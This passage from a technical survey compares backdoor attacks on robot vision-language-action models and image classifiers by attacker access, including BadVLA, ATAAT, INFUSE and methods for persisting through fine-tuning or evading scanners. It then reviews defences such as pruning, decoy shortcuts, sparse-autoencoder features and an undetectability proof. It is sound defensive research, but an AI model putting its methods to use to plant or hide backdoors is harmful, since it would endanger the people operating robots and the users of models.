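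| One participant in federated training | Each version of the shared model, and their own data and training, but not the averaging | All four families, on their own copy | Neurotoxin: 70 rounds instead of 17 in a small language model, but no clear gain in GPT-2 | How the families compare, especially when participants share only adapters |
| The whole training run | Data, losses, order of training and weights | All four families | BadVLA: almost total task failure. Separate adapters with gradient correction: about 18 points more targeted success | Parameter isolation against the other families |
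| Finished weights | Every weight, but perhaps no training data | Parameter isolation and direct edits, plus the other families if the attacker has data and computing power | ATAAT's isolated backdoor: 72.5% targeted success on Spatial. Lazarus: 99.7% prediction of the attacker's command | Isolation against a random mask, and against ATAAT's own data-only method |

### What access rules out

By definition, an attacker's access limits their options. Someone who only supplies training examples can't freeze part of the victim's model or teach it two tasks in separate phases.

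Even so, access limits the choice of strategy less than the mapping suggests, because an attacker can apply a strategy to a substitute model, as with PCGrad in the revocable backdoor. An attacker who supplies only data can't adjust the gradients in the victim's own training run, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attacker needed access only to the loss code to do so.

A much stronger claim is that the attacker's access determines which of the strategies available to them would work best. Only a direct comparison of those strategies can establish this.

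### Why greater access adds options

An attacker who controls training can usually poison the data too, as the one in *BadVLA* can. Let $A$ be the set of attacks possible with less access and $B$ the set possible with more. If $B$ contains everything in $A$, then

$$\max_{s \in A} V(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in B} V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ measures how well attack $s$ meets the attacker's goal. The best attack with more access is at least as good as the best with less, because the attacker can always fall back on the weaker attacker's method. But the inequality doesn't say which attack in $B$ is best. It could still be ordinary data poisoning.

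ATAAT's results illustrate this, since its data-only method outscored its weight-access method by 11 percentage points on Spatial. An attacker who can use the weight-access method already has clean examples, poisoned examples and the means to train the model, so they could instead add the data-only method's perturbations to their poisoned images and fine-tune the model on those. If that worked as well for them as for the data-only attacker, they would have no reason, on this measure, to choose the weight-access method.

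The data-only method might not work as well for an attacker with weight access, because that attacker starts with a model that has already learned its robot tasks, whereas the data-only attacker's examples were in the training data while the model was learning them. The two scores also don't prove that implicit decoupling is better than isolation, since the attacks used different triggers and different amounts of poison: 5% of the training data in one case and 200 samples in the other.

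The baselines in the same paper did better with more access. But Chen and colleagues say little about how they adapted the baselines, so it's hard to know what the extra access contributed.

A higher level of access doesn't always include everything a lower one allows. An attacker with only the finished weights may have no examples to poison, though they might be able to collect or simulate some. A federated participant controls their own training but may supply a smaller share of the data than a contributor to a central dataset. Abacha and colleagues describe how an attacker with several participants can also train each one on a different fragment of the trigger, so that no single update contains the whole pattern.

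### Comparisons at a single level of access

Two papers on robot models compare different methods for an attacker with the same access. Both found large differences, which access alone can't explain.

In the tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, the attacker controls training and poisons 1% of the demonstrations. The researchers kept the same optimised trigger and varied how the improved OpenVLA learned from the data. Each version ran 500 trials with the trigger and 500 without it.

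| Training method | Clean success | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Separate adapters | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Separate adapters with PCGrad | 90.6% | 73.4% |
| Separate adapters with the researchers' own gradient rule | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| Full method | 95.2% | 86.4% |

The researchers' gradient rule limits harm to the clean task while requiring some progress on the backdoor. The full method also rescales the backdoor adapter before merging both adapters into the model. With 500 trials per version, chance could easily produce a gap of three or four points, so the table doesn't show that either gradient rule changed attack success. The gap of almost 18 points between the full method and the shared adapter is too large to attribute to chance.

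The best result came from combining two families, separate modules and gradient combination, so an attacker with this access may not need to choose between them. The comparison leaves out parameter isolation and includes BadVLA's two-stage training only as a separate untargeted baseline.

*Pmeta-TLA* (2026) takes a similar approach in speech classifiers, using particular voice timbres as triggers. The attacker controls training, plants several backdoors at once and applies PCGrad to each backdoor gradient. This is a more direct example of combining gradients under full training control than the blind attack or the revocable backdoor, but it doesn't show that the strategy would also be best for a robot model.

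The other robot comparison concerns where to put a backdoor so that it survives later training. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a base model before its release but can't see or influence the user's fine-tuning. The attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor only into the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. The researchers compared this with two other locations and scored all three after the user's fine-tuning on clean data.

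| Where the attacker trained the backdoor | Average clean success | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that fine-tuning changes least | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 92.2% | 42.2% |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 85.3% | 10.8% |

All three attackers had the same access and trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, but their choice of where to put the backdoor made a difference of more than 80 points.

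### Why scores from different papers can't settle it

The best published scores at each access level are hard to compare because the papers measure different things, often on different versions of a model. BadVLA's scores on OpenVLA show how much these differences can matter.

| Tested by | Setting | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Attacker controls training | Performance lost with the trigger, adjusted for clean performance | 96% to 98% |
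| Li and colleagues | Attacker controls training | Any failure of the instructed task | 98% to 100% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Attacker controls training, with 1% of demonstrations poisoned | Any failure of the instructed task | 91.2%, or 75.9% on the improved OpenVLA |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues | After the user's clean fine-tuning | Same formula as *BadVLA* | 31.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapted for access to weights | Completion of the attacker's chosen action | 39.2% on Spatial |
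| Chen and colleagues | Adapted for data poisoning only | Completion of the attacker's chosen action | 13.1% on Spatial |

The last two rows are especially unfair to BadVLA, because it wasn't designed for targeted attacks. An attacker who controls only the data also can't use BadVLA's loss function or freeze the perception module, so it's unclear how much of the method remained after Chen and colleagues adapted it. The low scores show that this adaptation failed, but they don't show that staged training is worse than the strategies in ATAAT.

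Targeted and untargeted scores would be hard to compare even for an unmodified attack, and papers also define targeted success differently. Li and colleagues require the robot to reproduce the attacker's sequence of actions exactly, while Huang, Chen and colleagues require it to grasp the trigger object, release it in the right place and leave it stable.

Success rates for unpoisoned models differ just as much. On the suite of long tasks, Huang, Chen and colleagues cite 53.7% for the original OpenVLA, while *BadVLA* and Zhou, Wei and colleagues report 95% or more for what they also call OpenVLA. The latter two probably used the improved version. With that version, far fewer untargeted attack "successes" would be ordinary task failures.

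Adjusting for the baseline can also mislead when the baseline is low. In one of Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, an unpoisoned model put the object into a box in only 18% of trials. With INFUSE's trigger present, the rate fell to 2%. The formula gives an attack score of 88.9%, although the trigger changed the outcome in only about 16 out of 100 trials.

Papers disagree about which access level some attacks belong to. *BadVLA* describes an attacker who controls training, but Li and colleagues write that all existing backdoor attacks on robot models, including BadVLA, follow the data-poisoning approach. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also discusses BadVLA under attacks that inject poisoned samples. Another survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists the TrojanRobot attack as data poisoning, but Guo and colleagues say it adds a dedicated component to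 the model. Sorting published scores by access level would first require reclassifying the attacks.

### What else shapes the choice

The attacker's goal can make much of their access unnecessary. Ordinary poisoned data works nearly as well as BadVLA for making a robot fail, but the training method seems to matter more when the robot has to finish a long task that the attacker chooses.

How long the backdoor has to last may matter even more. ATAAT's isolation selects neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, whereas INFUSE selects parts of the model that barely change during fine-tuning. These properties are different, since the parts that INFUSE uses include the image encoder and the language model, which are important for processing clean inputs. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed these parts 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the parts that produce movements.

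But location can't fully explain INFUSE's persistence. BadVLA puts its backdoor in the perception module, which includes the image encoder, yet its score fell to 31.7% after fine-tuning. That result also conflicts with *BadVLA*'s own tests, in which the backdoor survived training on new tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues say BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. If the original tests kept the perception module frozen and the later ones didn't, that could explain part of the disagreement.

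Some backdoors have to survive distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate an existing one. Neurons that contribute little on clean inputs are poorly suited to these backdoors. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor passes to the student only if it affects the original model's outputs on the clean inputs used for distillation. The internal channels used by conventional backdoors contributed very little on clean images. The paper's own attack used channels that contributed nearly as much as ordinary ones, whereas parameter isolation aims to use channels that contribute little.

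Attackers who release a pretrained model have many other ways to make a backdoor last. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reviews attacks that align clean and backdoor gradients, tie the trigger to a fixed internal pattern, hide the backdoor in layers that users are likely to freeze, or prepare weights so that the backdoor activates only after fine-tuning. All of these attackers control the model only until they release it, so their access doesn't explain why they chose different methods.

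The risk of detection is another reason attackers' strategies differ. According to *Poison-then-Hide*, earlier attacks designed to survive fine-tuning often left the released model visibly compromised. The paper's attack suppresses the backdoor before release and relies on the user's fine-tuning to restore it. An attacker who expects no one to test the released model would have less reason to do this.

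A backdoor can also draw attention by activating at the wrong time. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the trigger object, a red cup, on the table while asking the robot to pick up a black bowl. The backdoor was supposed to stay inactive, and the robot still picked up the bowl in 92.1% of trials with ATAAT's backdoor, compared with 71.5% with BadVLA's. A targeted success rate doesn't measure how reliably a backdoor stays inactive in such cases, which matters to an attacker who uses an everyday object as a trigger.

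Attackers with the same control over the training data can differ in what they know about the victim's model. Someone who contributes a few demonstrations to a dataset has little control, but if the victim is fine-tuning OpenVLA, the attacker can download the same starting model and study it in detail. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker with the same control but no knowledge of the victim's architecture, weights or training. Such an attacker might avoid ATAAT's data-only method, which depends on a suitable substitute model, even though their access permits it.

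The mapping also leaves out access after training. To use Guo and colleagues' backdoor, the attacker has to set the robot arm's starting position. In the paper's hypothetical example, a maintenance technician does this during calibration.

### A test of the strong claim

To test whether access determines the best strategy, researchers would need to compare every feasible strategy at each access level. If the best strategy differed between two levels, even though both strategies were feasible at each, that would support the strong claim. If implicit decoupling, for example, worked best wherever it was feasible, access would only determine which strategies are available.

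The most informative test would compare an attacker who controls the whole training run with one who receives a finished model and enough data to train it further. Both could use all four families, so availability could not explain any difference in how the families rank. For an attacker with data-only access, the main comparison would be between implicit decoupling and a well-designed plain trigger. A federated test would also have to keep the number of honest participants and the averaging rule the same for every strategy.

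All the attacks should start from the same model and use the same trigger, target task and number of poisoned demonstrations. The researchers should tune the baselines as carefully as the new methods, because a badly tuned baseline can make any form of decoupling look necessary. They would also need an unpoisoned model tested with the trigger, ordinary poisoning without decoupling and, for parameter isolation, a random mask of the same size. Measuring gradient cosines and lengths in every run would show whether the successful attacks had less interference.

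The main measure should be how often the robot completes the attacker's task when its instructions ask for something else. The researchers should also report clean success and ordinary task failure, so that an attack can't score well by ruining the model. They should repeat these measurements after identical clean fine-tuning, since the best strategy for a fixed model may work poorly if the model is later fine-tuned.

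Each combination would also need several training runs. In Li and colleagues' tests on the robot model π0-fast, targeted success on Spatial was 44.4% with 2% of the data poisoned, 82.2% with 4% and 41.1% with 10%. It's hard to see why success would rise and then fall so sharply as more data is poisoned, so some of this may be variation between runs. If so, the 11-point gap between ATAAT's two methods could easily disappear if the tests were repeated.

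Finally, the test should cover several robot models. Li and colleagues found that adding a phrase to an object trigger raised targeted success on Spatial in OpenVLA, but lowered it from 67.8% to 53.3% in SpatialVLA. The ranking of two decoupling strategies might also reverse between models, but Chen and colleagues report success rates only for OpenVLA.

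## How can defenders find or remove a separated backdoor?

Separating a backdoor from the clean task can make it easier to remove. If the backdoor depends on neurons that the clean task hardly uses, a defender can delete those neurons without much harm to the model. In tests on image classifiers, pruning removed most backdoors, but the angle between the gradients poorly predicted which backdoors would survive.

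A defender's options depend on what they can see. For image classifiers, developers who control training have the most effective defences. Someone who receives only the finished weights can often remove a backdoor but can't be sure of detecting one. A proof from May 2026 suggests that some backdoors could escape every efficient detector.

### Does separation make a backdoor easier to remove?

Suppose a network has four neurons, and the clean task uses only the first three. The trigger works if it raises the target label's score by at least 2. In one model, the fourth neuron alone adds 4 to the score, so deleting it removes the backdoor and leaves the clean task intact. In another model, each neuron adds 1. Deleting the fourth neuron still leaves an increase of 3, so the defender would also have to delete two neurons that the clean task needs.

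Zhang and colleagues, studying image classifiers, predicted that pruning and unlearning would work best on highly orthogonal backdoors. They tested 12 defences against 14 attacks, and every defence failed against at least one attack.

Four of the defences try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning (2018) deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then briefly retrains the network. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns. SEAM (selective amnesia) makes the model forget what it has learned and then retrains it on the clean task. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 after each defence. Before the defences, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time.

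| Attack | Gradient angle | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Lira (learned faint noise) | 73° | 60.4% | 100% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| SIG (fence-like pattern) | 72° | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 65° | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Instagram (photo filter) | 62° | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reflection (blended reflection) | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
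| Composite (mix of ordinary features) | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

BadNets and Composite, which have the largest and smallest angles, fit the prediction that a larger angle makes a backdoor easier to remove, but several attacks in between don't. Lira and SIG survived fine-pruning and NAD despite their large angles, while both methods removed WaNet and Instagram. Across the 13 attacks with published angles, the rank correlation between angle and removal, measured by attack success after the defence, is only about 0.17 for fine-pruning and 0.26 for NAD. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger angle always went with more complete removal.

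The results also depended on the dataset. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign pictures, fine-pruning reduced Lira's success rate to 0.3% but left Instagram's at 77.8%, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result.

This may be partly because tasks with orthogonal gradients can still depend on the same weights. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero, but both tasks depend on both weights, so a defender couldn't remove only one task by deleting a weight.

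The results fit the prediction better when Zhang and colleagues varied the training for a single patch trigger. When the trigger's angle fell from 79° to between 47° and 50°, attack success after fine-pruning rose from about 1% to between 7% and 50%. But the training variations changed more than the angle, so they don't show that the angle caused the increase.

Fine-pruning is still worth trying. It brought attack success below 6% for ten of the 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, usually lowering clean accuracy by one to three points. SEAM was more reliable, leaving only three attacks with success rates above 4%. As with fine-tuning, though, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the removal worked.

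### Defences during training

A developer who trains on other people's data can inspect the examples and change how the model learns from them. Some older methods separate the two tasks to help the defender. Networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from 2021, sets aside the examples with unusually low loss early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. DBD, from 2022, decouples the training process. It first trains the feature layers without labels, so that the attacker's labels can't link the trigger to the target, and then reintroduces the labels that appear reliable.

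ABL and DBD can both harm a model trained on clean data, because they treat some examples as poisoned even when none are. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* that each method reduced accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 91% to about 70%.

Their own method gives the backdoor a decoy to settle in. Before training, the developer adds a small branch that runs from the input straight to the final classifier, alongside the main network. During training, the model's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

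$$P(x) = w_{\text{main}}\,P_{\text{main}}(x) + w_{\text{short}}\,P_{\text{short}}(x)$$

The shortcut is too shallow to learn the clean task well, but it quickly learns a simple link between a trigger and a label. After training, the developer deletes the shortcut, which should also remove the backdoor.

To see how the shortcut takes over, Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients at each branch's outputs, the scores it gives to the labels. They divided the length of the shortcut's gradient by that of the main network's. The ratio started at about 1 for all pictures and stayed near 1 for clean ones. For poisoned pictures, it rose above 20 with BadNets and above 1,000 with SIG and PCBA within the first six passes through the data.

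A case with two labels and equal branch weights shows how the ratio can become so large. If the shortcut gives the training label a probability of $p_{\text{short}}$ and the main network gives it $p_{\text{main}}$, then

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{short}}\,(1-p_{\text{short}})}{p_{\text{main}}\,(1-p_{\text{main}})}$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the ratio is about 90. Once the shortcut predicts the attacker's label, the combined prediction is good, so the main network gets very little correction. The ratio compares gradient lengths in two branches, not the directions of the clean and backdoor gradients, so it isn't evidence for or against gradient interference.

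This advantage doesn't last with the shortcut alone. The main network eventually learned the backdoor too, and attack success averaged 90.8% across five attacks. Zhu and colleagues add penalties that push the two branches' features and predictions apart and steer each branch away from what the other has already learned. They also give less weight to whichever branch is more certain about an example, so that the main network can still learn the easy clean images that the shortcut learned first. With all the penalties in place, average attack success fell to 0.5%, but the WaNet attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in every version that omitted one of the penalties.

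The table compares the method with older defences on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes. The results are averages over five attacks. Fine-pruning and NAD also used clean examples amounting to 5% of the data, which the decoy shortcut doesn't need.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 70.4% | 19.0% | 56.8% |
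| NAD | 64.8% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| ABL | 62.5% | 39.3% | 97.6% |
| DBD | 65.6% | 70.9% | 99.7% |
| Decoy shortcut | 74.4% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The decoy shortcut lengthened training on CIFAR-10 by only 27%, whereas DBD took 13 times as long as normal training. The decoy also worked against backdoors introduced during fine-tuning. On three pretrained vision transformers fine-tuned with 10% of the data poisoned, it reduced attack success from about 98% to below 1%.

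These are the strongest results for any defence discussed here, but all come from image classifiers. Robot models learn sequences of movements, and a small side branch might not absorb a backdoor that requires a long, skilled movement. No one has tested the method on ATAAT's perturbed images either.

Developers can also screen the data before the final training run. Activation clustering trains a model on the suspect data and groups the examples in each class by the model's internal activity, assuming that the poisoned ones will form their own group. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it found at least 97% of the poisoned examples for ten attacks and none for the other four. Spectre, which uses more robust statistics, found at least 80% for every attack except Reflection, where it found none. Spectre also wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean examples in most tests, a loss that is tolerable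 for a large image dataset but more serious for a robot dataset with a few dozen demonstrations per task.

### Inspecting a finished model

A company that downloads a model or pays someone else to train it may never see the training data. If it has some clean data of its own, it can prune the model or try to make it unlearn a backdoor, as in the tests above. It can also scan for a trigger.

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign any picture to a given class. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it flagged seven of the 14 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, while two other scanners, Pixel and ABS, flagged eight and six. All three missed the same five attacks, including WaNet, Reflection and Composite.

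Defenders can also train a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 30 clean and 30 poisoned models for each of three triggers. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 1.00 for a patch, 0.84 for a blended pattern and 0.62 for WaNet. To train it, the defender would need a collection of models with the same sort of backdoor.

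### Shared features in language models

Defenders would need less information about an attack if different backdoors used the same internal mechanisms. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms in six language models with 4 to 32 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and recorded which features differed most between the two.

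In the model Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one of them reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels a text's sentiment, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users in a particular country. Amplifying a feature could produce the backdoor's behaviour without any trigger, so the features help cause that behaviour.

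The sentiment backdoor in those figures came from fine-tuning. When the researchers planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing the best of the five features reduced the backdoor's success by only 42%. An attacker's access may therefore affect how well this defence works, although two backdoors are too few to establish a pattern.

The approach is promising but not yet reliable as a detector. The researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. On the largest model, a simpler probe for misaligned behaviour scored slightly higher (0.70 compared with 0.66). Because the classifier detects triggered prompts rather than backdoored models, a defender would have to run it on real traffic, and if triggers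 were rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

The features may be more useful to someone who fine-tunes a model on untrusted data. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the shared features from the model's activity during fine-tuning, which made the model less likely to learn a backdoor that relied on them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the country backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 9%, without the defender knowing either trigger. In one of the smaller models, however, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal backdoors were generally harder to suppress, and the researchers suggest this is because refusals overlap with the model's normal safety behaviour.

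### What the undetectability proof covers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker who can change the weights of a pretrained image classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect, even with full access to those weights. They argue that scanners therefore face a fundamental limit.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a harmless reference, which is the original classifier with a little random noise added to its weights. A detector's advantage is the difference between how often it flags each one:

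$$\text{advantage} = |\Pr(\text{flags backdoored model}) - \Pr(\text{flags reference})|$$

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. By the theorem, the advantage of any efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider. An efficient detector that caught most of these backdoors would therefore also flag most of the harmless references.

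This depends mainly on the assumption that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection has no efficient solution. The problem is to distinguish pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. Computer scientists widely believe this is infeasible when the extra variation is small enough, but no one has proved it. The original classifier must also choose its label by a clear margin on almost every input, and the added noise must be too small to change those choices. In nine combinations of network and dataset, the noisy reference agreed with the original on 97.2% to nearly 100% of pictures.

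The theorem also gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks, so it guarantees nothing about a network of a particular size. In the experiments, the noisy reference was always within 0.2 percentage points of the original's accuracy, but the backdoored versions of the two convolutional networks were about 6 to 9 points less accurate. Measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore separate many of these models from their references. No efficient test should be able to do that if the guarantee held at this size. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so the test would work much less well on them. To use this test, a customer would also need to know how accurate the clean model should be.

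Existing scanners did poorly when Choudhary and colleagues tested them. Neural Cleanse had an average advantage of 0.14, and two newer scanners, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had 0.01 and 0.21. Each comparison had only ten models on each side, so a scanner that flagged a third of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.17.

The result covers only image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, and it doesn't apply to defences that operate during training. A defender with a trusted original or a digital signature can still detect that someone has changed a model, and can reject every altered copy without knowing whether the alteration is a backdoor or harmless noise. The result also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on methods that neutralise backdoors without first detecting them, although ordinary fine-tuning worked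 for some of their models and had almost no effect on others.

### Testing defences on a robot model

Chen and colleagues tested six defences against the version of ATAAT that puts the backdoor in dormant neurons. Without a defence, the trigger worked in 94.5% of trials.

| Defence | What it does | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Compresses the camera image | 91.6% |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise to the camera image | 87.9% |
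| RoboGuard | Checks the robot's behaviour against safety rules | 78.5% |
| Neuron pruning | Deletes neurons from the model | 73.4% |
| SafeVLA | Trains the model further for safety | 65.3% |
| Circuit breakers | Cuts off unusual internal activity | 45.2% |

Changing the image had little effect, which is expected when the trigger is a real object or situation rather than a fine pattern of pixels. Circuit breakers worked best, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a backdoor in dormant neurons creates activity that the clean task doesn't. This supports the idea that separation makes a backdoor easier to find, but the attack still worked nearly half the time.

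The pruning result is surprising because, if the backdoor depends on dormant neurons, deleting them should remove almost all of it. The paper doesn't report how many neurons the researchers pruned or how they chose them, so they may have missed the important ones. Alternatively, the backdoor may have spread beyond the dormant neurons, since LoRA adapters share weights between neurons.

These are the red-cup trials described earlier, so in some of the "successful" attacks the robot may just have been following instructions normally, and some of the reduction may have come from the defence making the robot worse at following instructions. Clean success under these six defences would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

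For the data-only version of ATAAT, the researchers adapted two older detectors, STRIP and activation clustering, to robots and also measured false alarms. STRIP overlays other images on the camera view and checks whether the robot's actions stay constant, as they might if a trigger were controlling them. Activation clustering divides the model's internal states into two groups.

| Detector | Targeted attack success | False alarms on normal behaviour |
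|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | – |
| STRIP | 76.2% | 62.5% |
| Activation clustering | 27.1% | 18.4% |

Activation clustering stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. But if the false-alarm rate applies to whole tasks, the method would also interrupt 184 of every 1,000 normal tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the natural variety of robot movements. The method also looks for two groups whether or not a backdoor exists, so it can mistake two ordinary phases of a task, such as reaching and lifting, for clean and triggered behaviour. The false-alarm rates here come from the paper's table, since its text reverses them.

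A detector with this many false alarms could still be useful if an alarm only slowed the robot or prompted a person to check. Physical limits help even when detection fails. In their experiments on a real robot, the researchers used an emergency stop and software limits on the force at each joint.

### Could a gradient check catch backdoors before release?

Chen and colleagues also recommend "gradient consistency verification" before developers release a robot model, but they don't describe a procedure. The most obvious one would be to compute the gradient for each training example and look for examples whose gradients conflict with the rest.

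Only someone with the training examples could run this check. A customer with the finished weights can compute gradients for their own clean data, but not the backdoor gradient unless they know the trigger and what it is meant to do. The model's developer could run the check, as could an outside auditor with access to the data and to copies of the model saved during training. The saved copies matter because gradient measurements get noisier late in training.

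Even then, looking for conflicting gradients would miss many backdoors. The image backdoors described earlier had positive cosines with the clean task, and ATAAT's were close to zero. A cosine near zero isn't suspicious, because two harmless but unrelated tasks can produce one too. A negative cosine doesn't prove an attack either, since developers created PCGrad to deal with conflicts between legitimate tasks. If an attacker adds a backdoor by editing the weights, there are no training examples to check.

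Gradients may be more useful after a failure. Suppose a robot makes a strange movement whenever a certain object is in view. The developer could compute the gradient for that scene, treating the strange movement as the correct output, and search for training examples whose gradients have a large positive dot product with it. By the first-order rule, training on those examples pushed the model toward the movement. However, no one has shown that this kind of tracing finds poisoned robot demonstrations.

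### Matching checks to the attacker's access

Defenders often need to guard against more than one kind of attacker access. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on outside data needs to check for both poisoned data and altered weights. The table also includes federated training, where the server can compare participants' updates.

| Attacker's access | What the defender may have | Checks that address it | Main gap |
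|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data | The data and control of training | Screening examples, a decoy shortcut or, for language models, removing shared backdoor features during fine-tuning | No tests of decoy shortcuts or feature removal on robot models |
| One participant in federated training | Each participant's update | Comparing updates layer by layer, robust averaging | Secure aggregation hides individual updates |
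| The whole training run | The finished model and some clean data | Trigger scanners, pruning, unlearning | Some backdoors survive, and a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe |
| Finished weights | The received copy and perhaps a trusted original | Checking signatures and comparing the copy with the original, or pruning and unlearning if there is no original | Without an original, some backdoors may be undetectable |
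| Any of these | The running system | Monitoring internal activity, safety rules, limits on permissions and physical force | Detectors raise many false alarms, and limits reduce harm without removing the backdoor |
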